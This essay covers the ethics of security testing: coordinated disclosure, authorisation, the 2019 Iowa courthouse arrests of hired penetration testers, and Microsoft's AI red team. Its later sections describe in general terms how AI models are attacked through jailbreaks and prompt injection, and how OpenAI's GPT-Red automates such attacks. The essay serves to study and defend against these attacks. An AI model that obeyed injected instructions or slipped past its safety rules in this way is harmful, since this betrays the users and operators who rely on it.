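# Red teams, security researchers and the ethics of breaking in

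## Security testing, disclosure and permission: the basic ideas

Security testing means attacking a computer system as an intruder would in order to find its weaknesses. Some organisations employ testers, hire outside firms or offer rewards to strangers who find a weakness. Other researchers test uninvited and report what they find, and a few people take data from the systems they enter and publish it. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the work has spread to AI models, which can fail by producing dangerous text as well as by letting an intruder in. An invited tester and a criminal may use the same methods, so the methods alone don't show whether a break-in was acceptable. Most of the argument is about permission, the harm the test risked and what the tester did with the findings.

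### One vulnerability, from discovery to publication

Suppose a company sells appointment software to several hundred medical clinics, and a security researcher who is a patient at one of them notices a flaw. The software checks whether visitors have logged in, but not whether the appointments they ask to see are their own. This is a vulnerability, a weakness in a system that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. The CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group, has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. Its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), defines a vulnerability more formally as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. The word "implicit" matters here because the clinic probably never wrote down that patients may not read each other's bookings.

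To test her suspicion, she opens two accounts in her own name, logs in to one and looks for the other's booking. If it appears, she has a proof of concept, the smallest demonstration that a vulnerability is real, without having read anyone else's record. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and exploitation is the act of using it. A script that collected every booking in the clinic would be an exploit too, with far worse consequences than her test. Since the company does not yet know of the vulnerability and no fix exists, security people would call it a zero-day.

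She now reports it. Many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report, which systems they may test and what they must not do. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies. It advises companies to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two to three business days, and to keep reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. The company confirms the problem, ranks it against other work and writes a fix, which the researcher may test. Meanwhile both sides observe an embargo, an agreement among those who know of the vulnerability to keep it secret until a set date. If the company never answers, or if several companies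 use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT group can help handle the report.

Towards the end of the embargo, the company and the researcher exchange drafts of their public notices. The vulnerability gets a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue, so that everyone can tell which flaw a notice concerns. On the agreed day, the company releases the fix and both sides publish their notices. This process, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed date, is called coordinated disclosure.

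The clinics may still be at risk, because each one that runs its own copy of the software has to install the update to protect its patients. A vulnerability that is public or fixed but still unpatched on many systems is called an n-day. The CERT Coordination Center distinguishes the product, which the company repairs once, from its instances, the installations that somebody has to repair one by one.

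### Who gives permission

A penetration test is an agreed search for vulnerabilities in a defined set of systems within a fixed time. The tester's contract with the owner provides authorisation, which is permission to access or test a system, given by someone entitled to give it. The person who signs may lack that entitlement, as when a manager signs for a building or server that belongs to somebody else. A second document, the scope and rules of engagement, states what the testers may touch, when and by what methods, and whom to call if something goes wrong.

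In a red team exercise, the permission also comes from the organisation, but the limits are looser. The red team imitates an adversary to test the whole organisation, including its guards, staff and response to an alarm, and the defenders usually get no warning. The surprise is useful but dangerous, because a guard or police officer cannot tell a hired intruder from a real one. Red teamers who enter buildings therefore often carry a letter of authorisation with phone numbers for people who can vouch for them at night.

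A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities under published rules. Through it, the owner gives strangers permission in advance to test its systems. CISA recommends a broad scope, because arbitrary boundaries do not constrain attackers, but it also recommends limiting exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm a vulnerability. Its examples of activities to prohibit include introducing malware, copying or deleting data, knocking a service offline and tricking employees. The rules can also restrict what the finder says afterwards. According to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from the disclosure project disclose.io, most bounty programmes still leave publication up to the organisation, so many of the flaws they pay for may never become public.

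Uninvited research is done without permission, and only the law and the researcher's own restraint limit it. The patient in the example did this kind of research, unless the system's owner had published a policy that covered her. Without an agreement, the organisation also has little control over her. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023), a study in which Dutch researchers reported a real security issue to many organisations and analysed the responses, concludes that the recipient of such a report is in no position to demand a non-disclosure agreement, personal details or a timetable.

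### Red teams, from war games to AI models

According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), the US military coined "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in war games, and during the Cold War red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the formal use of the term to the 1960s at the latest. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own side and red for the enemy. These accounts are consistent if the US military coined the phrase using colours that came from the Prussian game. In the 1980s, the NSA brought the practice into computer security by using red teams to assess classified systems.

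AI developers then widened the meaning of red teaming. Their red teams still look for security holes, but they also try to make a model produce hateful, pornographic, biased or false output before ordinary users do so, on purpose or by accident, and this doesn't require breaking into anything. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers took part in such an exercise, some of them with no programming knowledge. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews in which professional red teamers disagreed about what the work is. Staff of contracted testing firms described a simulated attack that looks for technical risks, while employees of technology companies described a more interpretive judgement of a system's responses. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the idea has also narrowed, because red teaming began as a way of questioning whole plans and their underlying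 assumptions, and AI companies now mostly use it to probe a single finished model.

An AI flaw is any behaviour of an AI system that needs correcting, including safety failures that are not security vulnerabilities. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who propose a common reporting system in *FLARE-AI*, found that companies differ on which flaws they treat as vulnerabilities. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its reward programme for AI vulnerabilities and directs content violations to separate channels. Some flaws also have no obvious owner. CERT Coordination Center once issued a vulnerability note saying that specially altered inputs can mislead any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. It had no good answer to whom it should notify, because no single vendor could fix the problem.

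### Full disclosure, secrecy and the compromise

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a vulnerability without waiting for a fix. The best-known criticism of the practice dates from October 2001, after Code Red, Nimda and other worms (malicious programs that spread from computer to computer on their own) had done damage around the world. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting vulnerabilities. He pointed out that every one of the worms used vulnerabilities for which such instructions were available, and that some had copied the published code and file names. He argued that administrators need a patch but do not need to know how the attack works, any more than a person must know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin. He added that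 publication had not frightened users into protecting themselves. Vendors had released the patches before the worms appeared, in some cases as much as a year before, but few people had installed them. Culp wanted researchers to tell the vendor, wait for the patch and then publish everything users needed except the instructions for the attack.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected within weeks. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Schneier (2001) accused Microsoft of leading an effort to restrict information about vulnerabilities, and he summarized the case for full disclosure in a later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. His argument is economic. Users lose far more from a vulnerability than the software company does, so the company treats it as a public-relations problem and spends money only when the publicity is bad. In his account, companies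 ignored private reports, dismissed flaws as theoretical when researchers announced them without details, and released patches only after researchers published everything. He added that attackers are good at finding flaws on their own, so secrecy protects users less than it seems to.

Culp gives strong evidence that worm writers copied published work, but he does not show that vendors would have written those patches without the prospect of publication. The early arrival of the patches fits Schneier's account at least as well. Schneier, however, offers a history without figures, and pressure on vendors does not help users who never install the patch. Better data may be impossible to get. CERT Coordination Center's *Disclosure Choices* observes that the outcomes of non-disclosure are hard to study because the public never sees the vulnerabilities concerned.

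Coordinated disclosure borrows from both men. The finder warns the vendor privately but keeps the right to publish, usually after a deadline, which is often 90 days. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes this as today's de facto practice and treats full disclosure mainly as a way to deter vendors from refusing to cooperate. Schneier made a similar claim, that private disclosure works because full disclosure remains possible. People still disagree about how long to wait. CISA warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may discover the flaw independently, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

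Many coordinators no longer favour "responsible disclosure", an older name for the compromise. Vendors thought it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders thought it irresponsible to leave a flaw unfixed, so calling the compromise "responsible" implied that one side was right. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) makes the same criticism.

### Why the law looks at permission

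Computer-crime laws generally make it an offence to enter a system without authorisation, though statutes differ in what else they require. A good motive may influence a prosecutor or a sentence, but it does not usually make the access authorised. One practical reason is that an administrator who finds a stranger in patient records has to investigate, and perhaps shut the system down, whatever the stranger intended. Another is that a good motive is easy to claim afterwards. A thief caught early can always say that a report was on its way, whereas permission leaves evidence from before the event.

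This approach burdens good-faith research, meaning testing that aims to find and fix weaknesses while avoiding harm. Companies have threatened careful researchers with the laws they would use against thieves. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who keep to stated rules. CISA's sample wording goes further. In it, the supplier declares that it will consider research under the policy authorised, a status that good intentions alone could not give it, and undertakes to make this known if a third party takes legal action.

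A company can give permission to test only its own systems. If the appointment company runs the booking system on its own servers, its policy can cover the patient's test. If the clinic runs its own copy on its own server, she needs the clinic's permission.

### Ethical positions and five questions

Some people judge these cases by property and consent. They hold that entering a system uninvited wrongs its owner even if nothing breaks. This rule has the large advantage of being clear before anyone acts. But patients whose records are in a clinic's system do not own it, and an owner who refuses all testing exposes them to a risk they never accepted.

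Others judge by the consequences for the public. On this view, an uninvited test may be right if it closes a hole that criminals would have found, and staying silent may be wrong even when it is lawful. But other people suffer the harm if the tester misjudges the consequences, and outsiders rarely know how a live system will respond to an attack, or whether publication will reach defenders before it helps intruders.

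Professional duty is a further standard, and it depends on a person's role. A hired tester owes confidentiality to the client, and researchers have some duty to the users of the systems they study. Academic conferences enforce part of this. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) quotes the rules of two leading conferences. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy considers a window of 45 to 90 days between telling the vendor and publishing to be consistent with authors' obligations. USENIX Security may reject a paper if its authors delayed disclosure without a convincing ethical reason. These duties can conflict. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) describes a company researcher who reviews an anonymous manuscript and learns of a severe vulnerability in software that her employer supports. Telling her employer may protect many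 users, but it breaks the confidentiality that reviewers owe to authors.

No single position settles every case, but people with different positions can still agree on which facts they need. Five questions bring out most of those facts.

1. Who consented? The answer has to include whether that person was entitled to consent, and whether the testers stayed within the scope.
2. Whom could the work have harmed? The owner is the obvious candidate, but customers, patients, bystanders and the testers themselves may carry more of the risk.
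3. Did proving the point require exploitation? The patient with two accounts of her own could show the flaw without touching a stranger's record. A tester who goes further needs a reason.
4. What happened to any data that the tester saw? Looking at one record by accident, copying a database and handing it to a newspaper are different acts, even if the same vulnerability made all of them possible.
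5. Whom did the finder tell, and when? The vendor, the people at risk, the authorities and the public may each have a claim to know, and a delay that protects one of these groups can leave another exposed.

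## The Iowa courthouse arrests: testers with a contract

In September 2019, a sheriff in Iowa arrested two penetration testers at a courthouse that their client had asked them to test. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire, a cybersecurity company based in Colorado. Their client was the Iowa Judicial Branch, the state's court system, which wanted to know how well it protected confidential records. The testers had a contract, written rules of engagement and a signed letter of authorisation. That night, the sheriff objected that the state had no right to permit a break-in at a building owned by Dallas County.

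### The night of the test

The most detailed account of the night is *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court filing by Martin Diaz, who represented the testers in their lawsuit against the sheriff and the county. It gives the testers' side, but most of its times come from police cameras and much of the rest from sworn testimony.

DeMercurio and Wynn had already entered the Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines, where they left a business card on a desk. A court employee replied the next morning, "I guess I owe you a congratulations," according to McAndrew (2019), in *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement*. Around midnight after that exchange, they reached the Dallas County courthouse in Adel and found a door unlocked. They closed it, let it lock and opened it again with a plastic tool, so that they would be testing the building as it was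 meant to be secured. Then they set off the alarm on purpose and waited to see how the police would respond.

Accounts of the response time differ a little. Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that deputies arrived "just a few minutes later", and the local station Raccoon Valley Radio puts the alarm at around 12:30 a.m. Police video shows the first officer reaching the north doors at about 12:31. The testers didn't meet a deputy until almost 12:41, when they came down the stairs on the south side with their hands raised. "A few minutes" is a fair description of how long the police took to arrive, though they first spoke to the testers about ten minutes after that. The exact time of the alarm is uncertain, and the dispatch log does not always match the video.

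The testers handed over their driving licences and the letter. A sergeant called Andrew Shirley, one of the three court employees who had signed it, and Shirley confirmed that it covered the courthouse. At 12:54 a deputy told the testers they could leave. They stayed to answer questions from the officers, one of whom had asked how a person gets a job like that.

Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived at about 12:56, although nobody at the scene had asked for him. He told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the court. Less than a minute after reaching them, he asked an Adel police officer to take them into custody. The officer left instead, and his dashboard camera recorded him whispering that he was not arresting them. Leonard's own deputies handcuffed the testers at 1:04.

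### Jail, charges and settlement

DeMercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours in the county jail, accused of third-degree burglary and possession of burglar's tools. At a hearing that morning, the magistrate, who did not know that the courts had hired them, raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. Leonard testified that he had learned before the hearing that the people named in the letter were state employees. He also claimed that he and the county attorney, Chuck Sinnard, had told the magistrate that the men might be telling the truth. The *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts* records that Sinnard contradicted him under oath. The magistrate later said that she would have considered releasing the men without bail if she had known the facts.

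On 29 October, Sinnard reduced the charges to trespass, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 2020. Leonard still insisted that the testers had acted illegally, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026), Diaz announced that the county and the sheriff had settled the lawsuit on 21 January 2026 for $600,000, with no confidentiality clause. De Mercurio and Wynn wrote in their *Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. That claims too much, because a settlement is not a ruling, and this one left open whether the courts had the power to permit the entry.

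Judicial Branch officials had written the invitation and signed the letter, but the testers went to jail and the county paid the settlement. The testers had no legal remedy against the Judicial Branch because the state legislature had given it immunity.

### What the contract allowed

The two sides had signed a master agreement, a service order, rules of engagement and the letter, which was titled "Social Engineering Authorization". Social engineering usually means tricking people, but the rules also used the term for physical attacks on buildings. They listed five sites, including the Dallas County courthouse, and Coalfire was to test three of them. The testers could pick locks, and they could enter as long as they caused no significant damage, such as a broken window. According to Krebs on Security, they could not force doors open, try to subvert alarm systems or enter areas that required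 protective equipment.

The worst drafting concerned the hours. One clause allowed physical tests "during the day and evening". Another set a window in Mountain time, although Iowa is on Central time. The *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts* gives that window in one place as 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., which would cover the midnight entry. Elsewhere it quotes the sheriff's testimony and a November 2019 *Ars Technica* article by Dan Goodin, both of which give 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), court officials also told a state Senate committee in October 2019 that 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. were the normal hours, that tests outside them needed the Judicial Branch's approval, and that they knew of no request for it. The daytime window is therefore more likely. It makes the word "evening" hard to explain, since 6 p.m. Mountain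 time is only 7 p.m. in Iowa, but even a generous reading of "evening" barely reaches midnight.

The lock-picking clause favours the testers. Court officials told the senators that they had expected Coalfire to pick locks only on secured interior areas, which the courts controlled. But the contract excluded some areas of the Judicial Branch Building and none in the county courthouses, so Coalfire had reason to think the outer doors were included. Leonard argued that opening a latch with a plastic card amounted to forcing a door, though he accepted that he had heard of no damage. If opening a lock without damage counts as forcing a door, permission to pick locks covers almost nothing.

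Leonard also told Goodin that the men had tried to turn off the alarm. Coalfire denied this, and when Leonard was deposed, he could not point to any evidence for it. The testers said they had set the alarm off deliberately.

The contradictions seem to have come from reusing old paperwork. Coalfire drafted the 2019 contract from the documents for its 2015 tests of the courts, and no lawyer for the courts reviewed the new version. Court officials said that the 2015 tests had taken place during business hours, in areas under their control and without any breaking in. If so, court staff may have signed the 2019 contract expecting a repeat of those tests, while the testers followed its text.

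Not all the court staff shared the narrower view, however. The congratulations after the Des Moines entry suggest that at least one of them did not object to covert entry, and Shirley told the sergeant by phone that the letter covered the situation. A week after the arrests, the court administration said that it and Coalfire had "different interpretations of the scope", in a statement reprinted in Security Boulevard's *The Beans, Shall We Say, Have Been Spilt* (2019). It also maintained that it had not hired the company for "forced entry into a building" (Associated Press, 20 September 2019). The courts then paid an outside law firm to investigate. The firm found ambiguous contract language and misunderstandings about after-hours entry (Associated Press, 10 October 2019). It found no deception or ill intent on either side, though it had no information from the police or the county attorney.

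### Could the courts authorise entry to a county building?

Better drafting would not have answered Leonard's main objection, because nobody from the county had signed anything. It deserves more respect than Coalfire gave it, because county offices unconnected to the courts share the building and the sheriff is responsible for its security. Senator Amy Sinclair, who chaired the Senate committee, argued that the courts could not authorise a break-in at places they "neither own nor provide security for", as quoted in Security Today's *Justice Apologizes For Iowa Court System Authorizing Security Vulnerability Testing* (2019). Court officials conceded part of this. They had told Coalfire in 2015 that the courts did not control the courthouses, but might not have repeated it in 2019. A later Iowa Supreme Court order on judges who carry guns, quoted in The Gazette, also gives counties "primary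 responsibility for security in county courthouses".

In reply, the *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts* argues that the state and the county shared control. Iowa's constitution gives the state Supreme Court supervisory power over the district courts, and in 2017 the court used that power to ban weapons from courtrooms and the public areas of courthouses. A judge also chaired the Dallas County committee on courthouse security. These facts show that the courts could make security rules for the building, but not that they could let strangers through a door that also protected the county's offices. A tenant can hire someone to test the lock on its own office, but the front door of a shared building also concerns the landlord and the neighbours. On this evidence, the courts could probably authorise tests of their own rooms and computers but needed the county's agreement to test the rest of the building.

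That conclusion does not justify the arrests. Burglary generally requires an intent to commit a further crime inside, such as theft, and everything the deputies had learned suggested that the testers had no such intent. If the courts had exceeded their powers, the officials who signed the letter were at fault. Leonard could have sent the testers home and raised the matter with those officials in the morning.

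Leonard later gave another reason, that he did not believe the people named in the letter worked for the state. A careful officer might worry about that, since a burglar could print a letter with an accomplice's phone number on it. But in the video, as Diaz describes it, Leonard objects only that the building belongs to the county. He also conceded that his office could have looked up the names. He told Goodin that the testers' backpacks had reminded him of pressure-cooker bombs, yet no officer looked inside the backpacks before the arrest.

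### Should the police have known?

As is usual in a red team exercise, the courts did not want local police or security staff to know about the test. Kevin Schneider, the sheriff of neighbouring Polk County, told senators that deputies who answer an alarm go inside assuming a crime may be under way, and that organisers would normally tell his office about a test to avoid harm. A State Patrol lieutenant gave them a similar warning about the Judicial Branch Building.

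The people at risk include some who never agreed to take part. Leonard told a security conference that five deputies had driven at 140 miles an hour to reach the courthouse. Diaz replies that no dashboard camera shows a speed above 100. Even a slower emergency drive at night puts the deputies and other road users in some danger. McAndrew accepts that physical tests carry risks and points out that no officer drew a weapon in Adel. The people there deserve credit for that, but one calm encounter is little evidence of how the next will go.

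How much secrecy a test needs depends on what the client wants to learn. A tester looking for unlocked offices or unattended computers loses almost nothing if the police know about the test. A test of the alarm response has to be kept secret only from the people who respond. The sheriff or a senior dispatcher could know the date, say nothing to the patrol and step in if the response became dangerous. A sheriff might be tempted to warn his deputies so that they perform well, which is a reason to prefer the dispatcher.

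In October 2019, Chief Justice Mark Cady, who had apologised to both counties, issued new rules. Under them, Raccoon Valley Radio reported, the state court administrator must personally approve contracts for penetration tests, sheriffs and building security must be consulted, and every contract must state precisely what it permits and prohibits. Cady also banned physical break-ins and any entry outside business hours. The consultation was overdue, but daytime tests would miss problems like the courthouse door that the testers had found unlocked at midnight.

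### What a sound authorisation contains

The Iowa letter listed people in the courts' own administration, at least two of them IT managers. Such a letter needs signatures from whoever has authority over each thing the testers will touch. In Adel, the courts needed to sign for their rooms and records, and the county for the outer doors, the alarm and the shared corridors. Asking each signatory to list what they control would reveal any gap before the test begins. Computer systems need the same check, as shown by the later case of AI agents that entered real organisations while under test.

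The scope should list the doors, floors and systems that are open to testing, and state that everything else is off limits. The contract should give the testing hours in one place only, with dates, start and end times and the local time zone. If a night test needs separate approval, the testers should have it in writing before they set out. The contract should use plain verbs to describe prohibited acts. A clause such as "May open exterior locks without damage, may set off the alarm, may not disable it" would have removed two of Leonard's complaints. Because tests like this one involve several documents, the contract should also state which one prevails if they conflict.

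Someone must be available to answer the phone throughout the test. Shirley answered a little before one in the morning, and what he said satisfied the sergeant. An officer who doubted the letter itself would not have been satisfied, so the police need a way to check that doesn't depend on a document the suspects are carrying. The organiser could leave a sealed copy of the letter with the dispatcher, including the testers' names and photographs, or the officer could look up the client's number independently. Until one of these checks succeeds, officers should treat the people inside as real intruders, because a burglar might break in on the same night or claim to be part of the test.

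The contract should also specify who pays if the permission turns out to be defective. Coalfire posted the $100,000 bond and hired lawyers for its employees, but a tester who works alone may have no employer to do this.

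## Microsoft's AI red team: testing a company's own products

Microsoft employs a red team that attacks the company's AI products before release. Its members face little of the legal danger that the Iowa testers faced, because Microsoft controls the products and can authorize the tests. But Microsoft also wants to release those products, and it decides what happens to the team's findings.

The fullest account of the red team's work is *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a white paper Microsoft published in January 2025. Generative AI produces text, images or other content in response to a request. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, the paper covers 80 separate red-team operations on 100 products since 2021. Applications and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots, Microsoft's name for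 its AI assistants, 15%.

### Who does the testing

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that he founded the team in 2018, although CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) gives the year as 2019. At first the team attacked machine-learning systems much as security staff attack other software. Those methods stopped working in 2022, when the team got early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and had to rebuild its tools. It also had to reconsider whom to imitate, and now plays not only hostile governments and criminals but also what Siva Kumar calls "a teenager with a potty mouth", an ordinary user with no technical skill and plenty of time.

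By June 2026, Microsoft's AI red team included a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in bioweapons. In an earlier account, Siva Kumar also mentioned people with backgrounds in neuroscience, military veterans and former prisoners, and said that the members spoke 17 languages between them. Microsoft keeps the team separate from its traditional security red team, but the two increasingly work together because AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or processing refunds, have the weaknesses of both ordinary software and language models.

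The AI red team covers security and harmful output together because the company wants to examine all of a system's risks at once before the system reaches a customer, Siva Kumar explains in a Microsoft feature.

### How a product reaches the team

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes what happens before an AI product is released. Employees building the product answer a short set of factual questions about it, and an automatic system uses the answers to assign a risk level and a list of requirements. A central office also reviews "sensitive uses", meaning products that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Product groups do the basic testing themselves, while the red team concentrates on technology that is new and likely to have a large impact.

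Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars in a user's work account, took this route. Its ability to act on its own triggered a sensitive-use review. The reviewers and the red team then identified the main risks, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) and instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The developers tested for those risks and required the user's approval before the agent sends or changes anything, unless the user had already given permission in the original request. Microsoft offered the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

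The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 50% more than in 2024. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. These figures cover different periods, and one operation can cover several products, but they suggest that the red team never tests most new AI features. The initial screening is therefore very important, and it depends on answers from people who want to launch the product. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to this step.

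### Two tests that need different people

Microsoft's white paper divides a test into five parts: the system under test, the actor the tester imitates, the technique, the weakness that lets the technique work, and the impact. The actor may be an innocent user, as in two of the paper's cases.

| | Outdated video software | User in distress |
|---|---|---|
| System | An AI application that processes videos | A chatbot |
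| Actor | An attacker | Someone who is grieving or unwell |
| Technique | Uploading a specially made file | Holding a long conversation |
| Weakness | An old component with a known vulnerability | Inadequate safety training |
| Impact | Access to internal systems | Psychological harm or bad advice |

In the video case, the vulnerability allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests on his behalf. The server can often reach internal systems that the outsider cannot. The flaw was an n-day in an old component and had nothing to do with the AI model. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A security engineer can find this sort of problem by checking the versions of a product's components, but a tester who only types prompts into the model will probably miss it.

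Testers have no list of known vulnerabilities to check when they examine how a model responds to a distressed user, and developers have no patch to install. Siva Kumar's examples of distress range from losing a pet to feeling under the weather. The tester has to play such a person convincingly and then judge the replies. A reply can pass every filter for forbidden content and still be cold, or advise someone with a serious symptom to go back to bed, so people who know how patients and mourners talk have to help decide what a good answer is. The developers can then change the model's training or its standing instructions, but they have to repeat the conversations because a change that improves one answer may make another worse.

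Microsoft faced the same difficulty with Copilot Health, a service for personal health questions that it opened to some American users in May 2026. Its developers worried about a user who describes mild calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. A correct general answer could still be dangerous for that person, so the developers designed the service to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, helped evaluate it. Since the service can hold users' health records, it needs ordinary security testing just as much.

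### What software can test

Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT, a free tool the company released in 2024, to send prompts in bulk and help score the responses. Sending many prompts matters because the same prompt can produce different answers. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, told CSO Online that an attack might work once, ten times or ninety times in a hundred attempts.

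Suppose an attack works once in a hundred attempts, and that each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. A tester who stops after ten attempts will therefore probably miss an attack that someone willing to try a hundred times would probably get to work. A report that an attack failed is of little use unless it gives the number of attempts.

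Other judgements still require people. Siva Kumar says it takes an expert to assess whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as producing a workable recipe for a biological weapon. He argues that only people can decide whether an output is biased or makes them uncomfortable. Testers who grew up in a culture also notice offence or misunderstanding that translated English prompts would not reveal.

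OpenAI has taken automation further by training a model to attack its other models. It did so because, according to its *GPT‑Red* (2026), existing red-teaming methods do not scale and have become a bottleneck. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that the system sends a prompt, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt, dropping attacks that fail and developing those that work. It looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions a model is supposed to follow.

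Prompt injection suits this treatment because it is fairly easy to check whether the target model followed the planted instruction. Replies in a conversation about grief have no such test. A second AI model can grade them, but Microsoft researchers have found that this kind of grading can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

### What the company gains and what it controls

An internal team can test versions of a product that outsiders rarely see. When Microsoft developed MAI-Image-1, which makes pictures from written descriptions, its testers attacked the model first without safety filters and then with them. They could therefore tell which protection stopped which harmful image. They also noticed that the model might add children to a scene when nobody had asked for them, for example in a picture of people jumping on a trampoline. The developers made the child-safety filter stricter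 and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. An outside researcher could have reported the same problem after release, but by then anyone could have used the model.

The company also decides what the public learns. The case study of Copilot Cowork in Microsoft's 2026 report says tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks, but it doesn't give success rates or explain what the resistance was higher than. For MAI-Image-2, the next version of the picture model, testers examined more than 2,000 images by hand and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful. Microsoft doesn't give the number. It has a good reason to withhold working attacks, but a count of failures would help an attacker very little.

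Finally, the company can release a product whatever its testers find. Microsoft has some internal checks on that decision, including a council of senior executives, regular reports to a board committee and a whistleblowing policy that it recently updated to cover AI. These might help an employee who thinks a product is unsafe, but customers would not learn from them that the employee had objected. Schneier's old complaint, that users lose more from a flaw than the company does, applies here too.

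Outsiders continue to find flaws after release. Microsoft's report describes how external researchers discovered that Copilot could open files without recording it in the log that customers use to see who has read what. The company searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the gap, and fixed it. The miss is a reason to keep channels open for outsiders, though it does not discredit the internal testers, who cannot find everything. People who test AI models uninvited may have neither access nor legal protection, as a later section discusses.

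### The charge of security theatre

In January 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, came close to calling AI red-teaming security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. The researchers examined 104 research papers and six public exercises, including Microsoft's test of Bing Chat and OpenAI's test of GPT-4. They found no agreement on what red teams should look for, who should do the work or how to report it. They criticised the suggestion that red-teaming answers every concern about a model's safety, but did not call the tests useless.

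In two of the six exercises, experts worked for six or seven months before release, while crowd workers and volunteers in others spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. People with little time tended to return to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, leaving harder attacks untried. Only half of the exercises led to published, specific examples of harmful behaviour, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of them. Outsiders often could not verify developers' announcements that they had reduced a risk.

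All six exercises found problems, yet none led to a decision not to release the model. The Carnegie Mellon researchers suggest that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while external teams may recommend it but usually cannot enforce it. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Companies seldom publicise tests of products they abandon, so a search of public reports would tend to miss any release that a red team had stopped. The cases also date from 2023 or earlier, so they cannot show how developers treat such findings now.

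The researchers also criticize the field for putting too much effort into harms whose seriousness people dispute, such as offensive language. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with disputed harms, and 19 dealt only with harms that the researchers consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private information or phishing messages.

The imbalance is real, but the distinction they draw is hard to maintain. A company that tests whether its staff fall for phishing needs phishing messages, so even that example depends on context. People also disagree about how a chatbot should answer someone in distress, which makes the question harder to test but no less important.

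In a related complaint, Majumdar and colleagues argued in 2025 that red-teaming becomes performative unless the organisation records each finding, ranks it, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused a new problem. They also want red teams at every stage of a system's life, from deciding whether the task needs AI to handling the stored data when the system shuts down. Microsoft does better on this standard than their criticism of the industry suggests. Only about a quarter of the products in its white paper were models on their own, and in the video case the testers' finding led to a specific repair. However, the company chooses which examples to publish, and it naturally picks ones that ended well.

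### How developers answer

Microsoft's first answer is that red-teaming is meant to be used alongside other methods. In its post on the white paper, the company calls it the first step in identifying harms, before other teams measure and manage them. A red team can discover that a chatbot handles grief badly, but finding out how often requires a larger and more systematic test. This answers the charge that red-teaming is a poor measure of safety, but not the charge of poor reporting, since outsiders need to see the later measurements too.

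Microsoft's 2026 report says that its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in commonly used red-teaming metrics, meaning that the numbers may not measure what people think they measure. This finding from inside the industry supports the critics' case. Microsoft has since released ASSERT, an open-source framework that turns a written description of how a system should behave into repeatable tests.

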